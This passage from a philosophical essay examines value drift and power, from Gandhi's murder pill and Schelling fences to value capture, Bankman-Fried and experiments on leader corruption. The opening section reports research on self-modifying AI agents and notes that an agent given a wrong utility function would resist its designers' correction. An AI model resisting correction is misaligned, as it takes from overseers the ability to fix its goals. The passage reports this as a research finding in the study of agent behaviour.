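The realistic agent doesn't use the bug, because it still cares about chess and foresees that its changed self would play worse. To prove this, suppose a new way of choosing would do worse, by the agent's present values, after some event. In the model every event has some chance of happening, so adopting the new way has a strictly lower expected score than keeping the old one, and an agent that picks the best option won't adopt it. Whatever it does adopt is as good by its first utility function as what it had, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011),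 assumed that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues allow it to break ties in any way and still find that it makes only harmless changes.

All of this shows how an agent behaves if it judges the future by its present values, not that it should judge that way. Everitt and colleagues measure every agent's success by its first utility function, and they admit that the realistic agent's success by this measure is nearly a tautology. They also point out that if the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function and tried to correct it, the agent would resist. Similarly, a young nobleman with foolish ideals would hold on to them as firmly as one with wise ideals.

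The result about hedonistic agents is more useful here. There is always some change after which an agent would approve of everything, so the later self's approval can't be enough to justify a change. People who have given up what they once cared about often defend themselves by saying that they are happy with who they have become, but Gandhi could say the same after taking the pill.

### Changes that someone pays for

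A realistic agent will accept a change of values if it gets enough in return, judged by its present values. The theorem doesn't cover this case. Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes can't depend on how it has modified itself, so nobody in their model can notice the change and reward the agent for it.

An agent might sometimes benefit from changing its own values. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, suggests that a very poor system might take money to start promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would accept new goals that kept some of its old ones to avoid destruction. Bostrom mentions an agent that misses good deals because nobody trusts it. It might make keeping its word a final goal and let its partners check that it had. In his talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a less friendly version, in which an agent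 comes to value revenge, even at a cost to itself, and shows its enemies that it does.

In all these cases, the person still judges the trade by their present values, and the break-even formula shows when it is worth making. But some values can't be traded for any gain. A user of the forum LessWrong, erratio, asks whether anything could persuade Gandhi to take the murder pill, for example if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to finish a dangerous AI. Gandhi should consider it if he wants there to be as few deaths as possible, but he should refuse if he wants above all not to be a killer, since no number of lives saved would give him that.

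### Small steps and a fence

Selling one's values a little at a time may not be safer than selling them all at once, as Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* explains. Gandhi would refuse $1 million to take a pill that would make him a murderer. But he might accept $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder, because with 99% of his pacifism he still wouldn't kill anybody, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity. If he then gets the same offer again, he will be slightly less reluctant to murder when he considers it.

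Alexander supposes that each Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to 5% more murderous. The original Gandhi decides to take five pills and stop. But the 95% Gandhi will decide about the sixth, and he cares a little less about pacifism and doesn't mind going down to 90%. The 90% Gandhi doesn't mind going down to 85%. After twenty rounds Gandhi has $100 million and is murdering people in the streets of Delhi. Each Gandhi was right to accept the next few pills, judged by the values he had at the time.

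When the original Gandhi plans to stop at 95%, he makes the ignorant agent's mistake of assuming that he will still be the one deciding. A realistic Gandhi would notice that none of his later selves would stop. He would see the first pill as a choice between staying at 100% and ending at 0%, and he would refuse it, giving up what Alexander calls "basically a free million dollars".

This changes if the later Gandhis can also see ahead. Suppose each wants as much money as he can get without ending up more than five points below his current level, and refusing one pill ends the offers. A Gandhi at 5% or less will go all the way to 0%. A Gandhi at 6% refuses the next pill because it would turn him into someone who goes to 0%, six points below where he is now. Any Gandhi between 7% and 11% can therefore keep taking pills until he reaches 6%, but a Gandhi at 12% refuses because he would end up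 at 6%. By the same reasoning, every multiple of six is a stopping point, and the highest one below 100 is 96. The original Gandhi takes four pills, collects $4 million and stops without having to bind himself.

That result depends on a lot of foresight. Each Gandhi has to know exactly how much change the others will tolerate and where the slope ends. If the Gandhi at 96% takes one more pill without thinking ahead, the next Gandhi to refuse is the one at 90%, and if none of them think ahead, none will refuse. An official doesn't know how many more compromises are coming or how she will feel about them.

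Alexander's solution is a fence, a limit that Gandhi sets before taking the first pill. He could swear an oath to take only five. If he doesn't trust his own oath, he could leave the things he values most with a friend, who would destroy them if Gandhi took a sixth. The limit has to be a Schelling point, which Alexander describes as an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. He compares it to deciding in the evening to stop playing a computer game at midnight. When midnight comes, playing for ten more minutes will seem better than going to bed, and at ten past it will seem better again. But if midnight is the only limit the player believes he will respect, he is choosing between stopping then and playing all night.

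A fence only works if the later self would lose more than he gained by crossing it. The 95% Gandhi would get another $5 million by going down to 90%, so the friend has to be holding something worth more than that to him, which is hard to arrange because Gandhi owned almost nothing. The 95% Gandhi will also want to build a new fence at 90%, and his reasons will be just as good as the reasons for the first one. The friend has to stay firm too. The Russian chose his wife, who had a reason to give in because she was going to share the estates. An official is likely to choose a trusted colleague, who is probably making the same compromises.

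Real compromises also can't be measured in percentages. An official can't promise to keep 95% of her opposition to a war, because she won't know when it has dropped to 94%. But she can promise to resign if anyone asks her to write a public defence of the war. This test is cruder, since her opposition might fade before anyone asks, but she and her friend can both see whether the request has been made.

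The harder problem is that an effective commitment also binds a person who has good reason to break it. The nobleman's document will transfer the land whether he now objects out of greed or because he has learned that the peasants will lose it to moneylenders within a year.

### Values that a person cannot yet see

Three recent philosophers have defended changes in values that a realistic agent would refuse. To make their arguments easier to test, suppose a lawyer who has campaigned for years against solitary confinement becomes head of her state's prisons to end it. Eight years later, her prisons hold nearly as many people in solitary as when she arrived, and she calls her old aim naive.

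L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that we can't judge some changes beforehand. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way and also changes what she cares about most. Paul's main examples are having a child and, as a thought experiment, becoming a vampire. In the vampire case, all your friends have become vampires, and they tell you that it is wonderful and that you can't understand until you try it. On her view, you can't assign a value to a life like that, so you can't decide in the usual way. She suggests asking instead whether you want to find out what it is like and who you would become.

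The lawyer can't know beforehand how it will feel to answer the telephone at night after a prisoner has stabbed a guard. Paul's problem would be serious if she were choosing the job for the experience. But she is choosing it mainly to help prisoners, and she can count the people in solitary cells without knowing what it is like to run a prison. Wanting to find out who she would become is also a rather poor reason for taking charge of several thousand people. Paul's argument is stronger when limited to the claim that running prisons might teach the lawyer something about her aim that nobody could explain to her now. Former reformers will certainly tell her that it taught them something. She can't easily tell whether they are right or whether, like the vampires, they would approve of what they have become either way.

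Bostrom also discusses the prospective parent, who may predict that she will come to value her child for its own sake although she doesn't particularly like children now. He suggests that a realistic agent in her position may already want to become someone who cares about another person in that way. Agnes Callard gives an account of such wants in *Aspiration* (2018). Her example is a student who takes a music class because she hopes to love music that she doesn't yet enjoy. Until she appreciates the music, the student can't give her full reason for taking the class. She acts on a provisional reason, which Callard calls proleptic, and expects to understand it properly later. In Callard's account, the younger self tries to live up to a standard that the later self sets.

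This gives the head of prisons a respectable defence. She may have taken the job partly to become someone who understood prisons, and such a person might well find her old speeches embarrassing. In that case, her younger self would welcome the change. But unlike the music student, who was trying to love music, she wasn't trying to care less about solitary confinement. If she now does care less, she can't claim that she aspired to it. Callard also separates aspiration from ambition, which aims at things like wealth and power that people can appreciate before they have them. People who seek office usually have both motives, and after eight years they may be tempted to remember only the aspiration.

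Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) gives no single self the last word. It treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like a group that has to decide together. Each self scores each option, and the person chooses the option with the best weighted average. Suppose the lawyer foresees how the job will change her. Her present self gives it 2 out of 10, but the future head of prisons would give it 9. If she remains a campaigner, she will give that life 5 both now and later. If her later self has weight w and her present self has the rest, the job scores

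$$2(1-w) + 9w = 2 + 7w$$

This is more than 5 when w is above 3/7, or about 0.43. So she should take the job if her two selves count equally, and turn it down if her present self counts twice as much as her later one.

The method is fairer to the later self than the realistic agent is, but it gives a later self more influence for being complacent. If the job would make her so self-satisfied that she gave it 10, the required weight would fall to 3/8, even though the prisoners were no better off. This is a milder form of the chess program's trick. She could give less weight to later selves who have little in common with her, as Parfit's Complex View would allow, but that would discount a self who had learned a great deal as well as one who had merely grown comfortable. It is also unclear how to compare the scores, since a campaigner's 9 may not mean the same as an administrator's.

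Pettigrew's method also counts the values of her past self. In her eighth year she could sign an order closing the solitary cells, which the campaigner would have wanted more than anything. The campaigner's wish seems to deserve some weight, because she gave up her evenings for years to get her later self into the office. But if she wanted the cells closed only because she falsely believed that this would make prisoners safer, signing the order does not benefit her. So Pettigrew's method, too, gives a sensible answer only once we know what kind of change the head of prisons has undergone.

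### Telling drift from learning

Whether a change in values counts as drift depends on what we assume the earlier self knows when we ask whether she endorses it. If she knows only what she knew at the time, she will reject many improvements because she hasn't seen the reasons for them. But if we ask her after she has taken a pill that changes her values, she will endorse whatever values it gave her.

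Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia on AI alignment and mathematics, tries to find a position between these. It starts from the ordinary idea that a person can be wrong about what is right and can learn better, which differs from taking a pill that changes what she thinks. It then considers what a person would want if she knew more, had more time to consider moral arguments, or understood herself better. A man who wants revenge on the Capulets might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Another man believes he wants to outlaw green shoes out of the goodness of his heart. Arbital suggests that if he saw a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them and change his mind.

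Applying this test to the head of prisons means imagining that she goes back to her younger self and tries to persuade her with facts and arguments alone. If she brings records showing that attacks on prisoners tripled after she closed one solitary wing, the campaigner might well change her mind, because she wanted prisoners to suffer less. In that case the older woman has learned something. If she can say only that the campaigner would understand after a few years in the job, she has probably drifted. The test also explains why present values should have a special role without settling the matter. They are the only values a person can choose with, but for most people they include a wish not to be wrong.

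The test isn't reliable in every case. Someone with eight years' practice explaining herself to legislators could talk a young lawyer into many things. And if Paul is right that only experience can teach some things, the younger self would reject them even if they were true.

Asking whether the official changed a belief or a final value doesn't settle the matter either. She may come to believe that a war is saving lives because believing it makes her work bearable. She would then use her power to support the war even though her final values hadn't changed. The printout Arbital describes would reveal this, but no one has one.

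The direction of her changes of mind is some evidence of whether she is learning or drifting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when officials learn, they move towards their superiors' view half the time, and that when they drift, they do so 95% of the time. Five convenient changes in a row would then multiply the odds of drift over learning by about 25. A single inconvenient change would divide those odds by ten, so it is stronger evidence than several convenient ones. But her superiors may often be right. If learning moves officials towards them 80% of the time, five convenient changes multiply the odds of drift by only about 2.4.

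It also helps to ask people who have seen the same evidence and gain nothing from either answer. The head of prisons could ask a retired prison doctor whether the records show what she thinks they show. If the doctor agrees with her, her salary is less likely to explain her view.

A person can make this easier by deciding early what would count as a good reason to change her mind. The nobleman could have asked his wife to consent if other estates had also been given away and the peasants had lost everything, and to refuse if he only told her that he had grown up. He couldn't have listed every good reason in advance, so for any other reason she would have had to judge whether he had learned something or had just got used to the idea of owning the land.

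## How a means turns into an end

A person can come to love power without deciding to. At first she wants it for what she can do with it, and years later she wants it whether or not she does anything with it. Her final values have then changed, and she probably can't say when.

### Money, power and fame

Mill begins with money in *Utilitarianism* (1863), saying that coins are originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles and are worth only what they will buy. But people who keep using money to get what they want come to associate it with those things, until they want the money itself. Having it makes them happy and failing to get it makes them unhappy. By then, Mill says, money has become part of their happiness, much as music is for someone who loves it.

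He mentions two signs of the change. People often want to possess money more than they want to use it, and their desire for it can keep growing while the desires it once helped them satisfy fade. An old man shows both signs if he no longer wants to travel or entertain but minds losing a hundred pounds more than ever.

Mill thinks that power and fame, unlike money, give some immediate pleasure, but that their strongest attraction is how immensely they help people get everything else they want. In some people the desire for them becomes stronger than any other. Each promotion has brought the foreign ministry official a minister who returns her calls and friends who listen when she talks about her work. After fifteen years she may want the next promotion for its own sake.

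Mill also describes people who carry on without any such love, doing from habit what they once did for a reason. They may even want a thing only because they are used to pursuing it. The official might apply for a post at fifty because she has applied for one every few years since she was twenty-five, though she doesn't expect to enjoy it.

The evidence for all this comes from introspection and from watching other people. It is enough to make the process believable, but it doesn't show how many people who seek power end up this way. Mill also holds that people desire nothing except happiness, its parts and the means to it. That is much more doubtful, but his account of money doesn't depend on it. Someone could come to want power for its own sake and be miserable with it.

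### Why the most useful means are the likeliest to become ends

In *Philosophy of Money*, the German sociologist Georg Simmel explains why people come to love money for its own sake, when few come to love bus tickets that way, although both are means to other things. He calls money the absolute means because it has no purpose of its own and can serve countless purposes. If someone gives up a journey, she has no further use for the ticket, but she can still use her money for something else, so nothing prompts her to stop wanting it.

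Waggish, a blog with a commentary on the book, explains the attraction by adding up everything that money could buy. The total is worth far more than any one purchase, so money comes to seem worth more than anything it actually buys. This is a mistake, because the same money can't buy everything in the total. A thousand dollars that could pay for a holiday or a new boiler, but not both, is worth about as much as the better of the two. Keeping it is worth a little more while the owner doesn't know which is better, but only if she eventually chooses.

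Simmel's reasoning implies that the more purposes a kind of power serves, the more likely it is to become an end. A seat on the committee that licenses fishing boats is useful mainly to someone who cares about fishing, but a minister's trust helps with almost anything. An official who loses interest in the war will therefore still find reasons to protect that trust.

Simmel compares greed and avarice with the behaviour of collectors who lock up precious things and guard them jealously but never enjoy them. Such a collector values simply owning them. An official can collect favours in the same way, never asking for anything even when half the cabinet owes her a favour.

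He also thought that the desire for money was strongest in periods when other final ends, such as religious ones, had weakened. His examples are Greece and Rome in decline and his own time. This is his interpretation of history, and he gives no figures to support it, but something similar could happen in a single life. For example, an official who no longer sees the friends she used to march with has one less thing to weigh against her rank.

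Means also become ends for a practical reason. Nobody can work out every decision from her final values, so people adopt standing aims, such as keeping the minister's trust, and make other plans that depend on them. The official buys a flat near the ministry, marries a colleague and trains two assistants whose careers depend on hers. By then she would find it very hard to drop the aim, even if her original reason for it were gone. But this doesn't always happen, since plenty of people work for thirty years in jobs they never come to love and leave as soon as they can afford to.

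Yudkowsky doubts that people often lose track of their own plans. In *Lost Purposes*, he imagines driving to the supermarket for chocolate, which requires opening the car door. If the supermarket has no chocolate, you don't keep opening and slamming the door, though you might well do so all day if someone paid you each time you opened it. He thinks purposes get lost when incentives have to pass through large organisations, which can reward only what they can measure today. One Soviet shoe factory, for example, exceeded its quota by making lots of tiny shoes.

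Mill's lover of money is a counterexample, since he counts his money without anyone rewarding him for it. But Yudkowsky's example helps to explain why a means is more likely to turn into an end in a career than on a shopping trip. A trip to buy chocolate takes half an hour, and at the end you know whether it worked. The official's plan takes twenty years, and her employer rewards each advance with salary, rank and praise, whether or not she still remembers her original goal.

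### When a number takes over

Influence is hard to observe, so people who seek it usually track something easier, such as money raised, rank or followers. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) explains how such a measure can replace what it was meant to measure. In his account, value capture happens when someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number. She takes on the simple version without adapting it to her own circumstances, and it comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life.

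A relative of Nguyen's planned a long holiday in Europe with two old friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera with her because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but steps were the only one of the three they had a device to count.

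His main evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, they had different missions, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, a school with an unusual mission, such as serving poor local communities, would drop in the rankings and lose donations and applicants. Most schools gave up their original missions. Administrators could have done this under pressure without changing their values. But most applicants seemed to care about the rankings directly, and Nguyen considers this a clear case of value capture. The evidence about applicants comes from what they wrote in online discussions, however, and some may have cared about rankings only because employers do.

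The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is in one way a better test, because no concrete reward depended on a country's rank. The committee behind it published a long report calling the ranking a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, readers largely ignored the report, and governments all over the world became very keen to move up. They may have wanted the prestige of a high rank, but the ranking itself had created that prestige.

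Suppose a tenant starts making videos to get the council to replace the flammable cladding on her tower block. She needs an audience, because councillors can easily ignore one angry tenant. Her video about the cladding gets 300 views. A video in which she laughs at a film star's kitchen gets 40,000, so she makes more of those. Two years later she has 200,000 followers, hardly any of whom can vote in her city, and she hasn't mentioned the cladding since the spring. She wanted followers to gain influence, and influence to get the cladding replaced, but she now plans her week around her follower count.

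Money and rank can mislead people in similar ways. A fundraiser's total includes money that donors will let her spend only on their own projects. An official's rank reflects how many people report to her, but not how many subjects she can no longer raise without risking her position. At best, these numbers measure a person's power, but not her retained share, the part she can still use for her own values.

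If asked, the tenant would probably say, sincerely, that she was doing it all for the cladding. Nguyen calls this application capture. His example is an academic who would always describe her values as truth, wisdom and understanding, but judges each article by its citations and the journal's status, and then writes more articles like the ones that scored well. So asking someone what she values won't show whether she has come to judge by a number instead.

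A person can also use a number without being captured by it. Nguyen describes someone who wants to work for immigration reform and knows that a highly ranked law school would give her influence. She looks at the rankings, but seeks a compromise between a school that will give her the power she needs and one that will teach her the work. People who use a measure this way check from time to time whether it still serves their purpose, and change or drop it if it doesn't. The tenant, for example, could ask herself every month whether any councillor had mentioned the cladding.

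This takes more discipline than it seems. Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit for their health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten about both. In a preprint of the paper, he argues that clear and simple measures have a competitive advantage both when people reason privately and when they justify themselves to others. A sponsor will understand at once if the tenant tells him that she gained 50,000 followers this year, but he will have questions if she says that two councillors seem slightly less hostile.

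### Keeping one's powder dry

These numbers tend to rise when people acquire power and fall when they use it. A campaigner has less money after she spends it and fewer followers after she says something unpopular. Anyone who judges herself by these numbers therefore always has a reason to put off using her power.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about risks from AI, suggests in *Does power corrupt?* that people can often make up later for harm they do on the way to power. A commenter replied that this is fine up to a point, but that powerful people are tempted to keep putting off using their power to do the right thing. They tell themselves that if they save it, they can use it for something even better later. The commenter thinks this is sometimes true but often a rationalisation, because people can always tell themselves this.

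The reader gives the example of the many Republican politicians and staffers who said off the record that Donald Trump was corrupt and unfit to be president, but said nothing in public. They commonly explained that they were saving their influence for a more crucial moment. For most of them, the reader says, that moment never came, not even after January 6th. Others who have watched people seek influence for altruistic reasons have had a similar impression, and often didn't see those people use any of it.

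These observations are anecdotal, since nobody has counted how many people waited or how many of them eventually acted. Outsiders also can't distinguish influence used in a private conversation from influence never used. And some of the silent politicians may simply have wanted to keep their jobs.

Still, the reader is right that the excuse is weak. The official can say "I could do more later" in any year of her career, whether or not it is true. If she would say it either way, her saying it is no evidence that she should wait.

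Sometimes she should wait. Suppose she can ask the minister for one large favour, either to publish a report on civilian deaths or to stop a shipment of arms. Each request has an independent 50% chance of doing 10 units of good and otherwise does none. If she asks now, she has to guess, so she can expect 5 units. In a year she will know which requests would work. There is a 75% chance that at least one would, so waiting seems to be worth 7.5 units.

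But waiting is worth 7.5 only if she is certain to ask later. If the probability that she will is p, waiting is worth 7.5p, which is more than 5 only if p is above two thirds. Someone who has let three of her last four opportunities pass should probably put p closer to a quarter. Waiting is then worth about 1.9, so she should ask now, even though she doesn't yet know which request is better.

A person with a good reason to wait can usually say what she is waiting for. "I'll speak when the committee votes on the budget in March" names a definite occasion, unlike "I'll speak when it really matters." She should also be able to say what she will gain by waiting, such as a seat on that committee. If March comes and she decides to wait until autumn, she may have a good reason, but each delay makes her harder to believe. It is also a bad sign if she never uses her influence on small matters, where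 she would risk little.

The comparison with gunpowder makes waiting seem safer than it is. Gunpowder keeps if it stays dry, but an official's influence depends on other people, and she may lose it while she waits if the minister who trusts her retires. Using her influence may also increase it, because someone who takes her advice and is glad of it will be more likely to take it again.

Some power has an effect even when nobody uses it. If the minister drops a plan because he thinks the official would resign over it, she has influenced him, though nobody else may ever know. But this only works if he believes she would resign, and since she has stayed silent for fifteen years, he probably doesn't.

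She may also be holding out for an occasion that is clearly better than all the others. In *Choosing Ends*, the philosopher David Schmidtz considers a man who wants to buy a car and can't find one that is clearly the best. Eventually waiting becomes too much of a burden, and it is rational for him to pick one. Likewise, the official doesn't need to prove that today is the best day of her career to object, because at some point taking any reasonable occasion is better than letting another go by.

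### Whether an acquired end can be justified

Mill saw nothing wrong with a means becoming an end. He thought people come to love virtue this way, wanting it at first because it brings pleasure and protects them from pain, and later for itself. Life would be a poor thing, he says, if people could not come to enjoy things they were once indifferent to. So we can't object to someone's love of power merely because she first wanted power for something else. If she now wants it for its own sake and has it, she isn't irrational by her present values.

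She may still have lost nearly everything by her original values, which are the ones the argument about worthless power concerns. Mill says that the love of money, power or fame often makes a person harmful to those around him, while nothing makes him so much of a blessing to them as the love of virtue. He would therefore tolerate the love of power only until it did more harm than good, but would have people cultivate the love of virtue as strongly as they can.

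For the official, the difference in how she would behave matters more. If she comes to love honesty for its own sake, she will be honest even when it doesn't pay, so other people can rely on her more than before. But if she comes to love power for its own sake, she will be less willing to risk it, and she usually can't oppose the minister without risking it. Loving power can therefore make people less likely to use it for anything else. There are exceptions, such as a politician who serves her voters well because she loves her seat and they can take it away.

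Schmidtz shows how someone could even have a good reason to acquire a new final end. He distinguishes a person's reasons for choosing an end from her reasons for pursuing it afterwards. For example, he may have cultivated his love of writing partly because it would help him get a job at a research university, but he can now write for the love of it, and may well still want to after he retires.

Schmidtz's main example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but has no idea which. He calls a wish like hers a maieutic end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because she satisfies it by giving birth to other ends. Once she decides to become a surgeon, she no longer needs to look for a career and can pursue surgery for its own sake. Her choice is still rational, because it serves a wish she has when she makes it.

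By this standard, the official might have been right to let herself come to love politics. People who love politics will put up with more of it, so she may have had a better chance of reaching a post from which she could oppose the war. But if her love of the post then kept her silent, it did not help her oppose the war. It may still have given her work that she could throw herself into, which she presumably also wanted. Her love of power could therefore have been a reasonable basis for choosing what to do with her life, even if it was a very bad way of stopping a war.

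Schmidtz also offers rough guides for comparing ends, though he doesn't think there is a recipe. A good end feels important to the person who has it, draws on her talents, and is hard without being overwhelming. It also helps if other people depend on her. Being high on drugs is a poor end by these standards, because it makes a person less able to pursue anything else and stops others from depending on him. Power does fairly well, because high office is difficult and rewards skill, and many people depend on whoever holds it. But these guides are mostly about what is good for the official, so she could satisfy all of them and still do nothing for people like those whose deaths once made her want the job.

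Power is a worse end to have when it crowds out all others. Schmidtz imagines a chess grand master who finds chess supremely important, partly because he is losing the capacity to care about anything else. He may be as satisfied as he can now be, and still have less to live for than if he had chosen differently. If he ever tires of chess, he will have nothing left to live for. Schmidtz is cautious about judging such people, and notes that the mathematician Paul Erdős, who had no family, job or home, lived to eighty-three and published around fifteen hundred papers.

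An official who cares only about her rank is more vulnerable than either of them. Erdős could do mathematics anywhere, but a new government can take away her rank in an afternoon. If that happens, she may not be able to go back to caring about the war. Schmidtz points out that a woman who loses her husband doesn't simply go back to looking for one. She has grown into the life she chose, and it takes her a long time to want another.

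## Whether power changes people or selects them

A corruption effect occurs when seeking or holding power changes a person for the worse. A selection effect occurs when certain kinds of people win power more often, without anyone changing. Suppose an official cares only about her rank after twenty years in a ministry. She may have changed on the way up, or she may always have been like that while colleagues who cared more about the war stopped applying for promotion. A visitor couldn't tell which had happened, because the senior officials would love power either way.

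### Acton's letter

Lord Acton, an English Catholic historian, wrote that "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely" in a letter to Mandell Creighton in April 1887. Creighton had written a history of the papacy, and Acton had criticised it in a journal that Creighton edited. Creighton printed the review but objected to it in private, according to First Things' *Power and corruption*.

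In his reply, printed in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, Acton complains that Creighton called the later medieval popes tolerant and enlightened, although they had built a system of persecution with its own courts and laws. He also rejects Creighton's view that historians should presume that popes and kings did no wrong. Just before his famous sentence about power corrupting, he says that any presumption should be against people with power and should grow with their power, since historians have to hold them responsible where the law doesn't.

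Acton was telling historians how to judge dead rulers. He complained that people would hang a man of no position like Ravaillac, who killed a French king, but excuse Elizabeth I, who was said to have asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots. He wasn't advising anyone on whether to seek office, and he gave no evidence that office had made Elizabeth worse.

Acton's next sentence begins "Great men are almost always bad men". He says this is true even of men who have only influence, and truer still once the corrupting effect of authority is added. He therefore thought something besides authority tends to make great men bad, and selection may be part of the explanation. Whether power corrupts rulers or selects bad ones affects how much we should blame them. The historian Herbert Butterfield noted that Acton's thesis could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn him. Elizabeth could be partly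 excused if the throne corrupted her, but not if she got and kept it because she was ruthless.

### Opposite advice

Cotra points out that good people should avoid power if it corrupts, but if bad people are merely more likely to win it, good people should try to win some themselves to offset bad people's influence.

Cotra suspects that selection is the more robust pattern. She says the most powerful people tend to be those who wanted power so much that they gave up decency, comfort and happiness for it. Few people are clearly known to have sought power to improve the world, but she thinks many of them turned out fine. She mentions Martin Luther King and Nelson Mandela as people who probably sought more power to do more good.

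She also sees ways power can corrupt. Powerful people can get a distorted view of the world because those who want favours try to stay on their good side. They may also get used to living well and then find it hard to choose anything that would end it. Neither effect requires a change in their final values.

Cotra's advice to seek power if selection is the main problem assumes that a person can tell she is one of the good ones. It also overlooks why bad people win more often. If they win because they are willing to lie to a rival's backers, an honest candidate who wants to beat them has to lie too or accept worse odds. If she starts lying, the contest has changed her as well as selecting among candidates.

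### Sam Bankman-Fried

The best-known recent case is Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, interviewed him as a model of an ambitious, high-impact career. In two years he had gone from relative obscurity to the largest single source of money committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a New York court convicted him on seven counts, which the New Statesman (2023) describes as fraud and money laundering. The interview now carries a note withdrawing the endorsement.

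In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, an interview recorded in January 2022, before FTX collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen described a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 percent chance of losing it. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried first checked that the two Earths couldn't interact. If they could, people might have settled the second one anyway, so it would add less value. On that condition, he was willing to keep playing. Gleb Tsipursky (2022) recounts the exchange in an article linking this attitude to the fall of FTX.

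Each round raises the expected number of Earths by only 2%. After ten rounds the expected number is about 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840.

Cotra calls Bankman-Fried an extreme non-example of power corrupting. She thinks he was the same double-or-nothing utilitarian before he had billions, while he had them and after he lost them. She attributes much of the danger to an ideology he sincerely held, and takes his case to show that corrupt people gain power. Judged by his own values, his retained share may have been close to one throughout.

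Some evidence from before he was rich supports her. A column on Cryptonewz (2023) relays Time's reporting that people warned leading effective altruists about his honesty as early as 2018, and that staff at Alameda tried to push him out. But he was running a trading firm by then, so this doesn't show what he was like without any power. The conversation with Cowen shows even less, because he was already a billionaire.

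The New Statesman treats the Bankman-Fried affair mostly as a story about politics and the corrupting influence of power and money, both on him and on the philosophers around him. The philosophers had less power than he did, but they had a generous donor to lose, so they are a better place to look for a corruption effect. An essay in The Philosopher also criticizes effective altruists for thinking about power only in terms of efficiency, and suggests they should have read Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* as well as Peter Singer.

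Both readings assume that Bankman-Fried once meant what he said about helping others. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less sure. In *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience*, he describes surprising cynicism in Bankman-Fried's interview with the journalist Kelsey Piper after the collapse, and says he doesn't know what to make of it. If Bankman-Fried was cynical from the start, neither power nor idealism explains much of his conduct.

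It is hard to choose between these readings, partly because a person who would misuse customers' money can't do so until he has customers. Someone can behave much worse with power than without it even though only his opportunities have changed.

Winners can also differ from everyone else in their willingness to take risks. Bankman-Fried told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people trying to help the world would be over-represented among the most successful and maybe the least successful. A person who spends money on himself soon has enough, but a donor can always find another use for it, so she has less reason to avoid large risks. If 1,024 people each bet everything for ten rounds in Young's casino, on average one ends up very rich and the rest have nothing. A magazine that profiles the richest people will interview only the winner, and readers may conclude that wealth makes people reckless, even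 though the winner took those risks before becoming rich.

### Experiments that hand out power

Studying people who already have power can't show whether power corrupted them, because they may have been corrupt when they sought it. Psychologists can avoid this problem by giving power to people at random.

In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), David Kipnis had 28 students manage workers in a simulated task. He gave half of the students institutional powers over their workers, and almost all of them used these powers. Having the powers also affected how the managers rated their own performance and their workers'. But with only 14 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, of about one standard deviation. A small pilot replication, MacLellan's *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (2013), got contrasting results.

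The most careful experiments are in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, by Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), who used real money. The first randomly assigned 162 of 478 business students at a Swiss university to be leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about pay for herself and her followers, who sat in the same room. She could leave the default split alone, give up 10 points to raise her followers' total by 20, or take 50 points for herself, which cost her followers 60 in total. Some leaders had a fourth option, to take 150 points at a cost of 180 to their followers. This table gives the estimated chance that a leader took points at her followers' expense.

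| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The leaders with the most power were twice as likely to do it as those with the least. Power was assigned at random, so selection can't explain the difference.

Bendahan and colleagues explain it with a model of a leader's conscience. Let x be how much she takes, l her gain from each unit, L what she starts with, and n the most that the people around her consider acceptable. With θ for the discomfort she feels about each unit beyond n, her satisfaction is

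$$U(x) = L + lx - \theta(p)\,\max(x-n,\,0)$$

She goes beyond the norm if l is larger than θ. Bendahan and colleagues assume that θ falls as her power p rises, so the same theft bothers her less, which would be a corruption effect.

But the results are also consistent with power leaving a leader's conscience unchanged. Suppose that breaking the norm bothers a leader as much as losing 100 points would. She will turn down 50 points for breaking it but accept 150. And if she gains 50 points at the expense of three followers instead of one, each loses 20 points rather than 60, which she may mind less. Power outside the laboratory also brings larger prizes and spreads the harm over more people, so the finding matters to anyone living under a leader, even though it doesn't show that the leader's values changed.

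The second experiment followed leaders over time. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students voted on what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% chose the selfish option. Bendahan and colleagues told everyone the result and then made 168 of the students leaders for fifteen rounds. Of these, 72 gained two more followers after round five and the fourth option after round ten, while the other 96 kept one follower and three options.

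Most leaders broke the standard they had voted for. Among leaders who had voted against the selfish option, 47% of those with little power never took it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who had gained power. The estimated chance of behaving selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then 39% among leaders who gained power, while it stayed at about 14% among the others.

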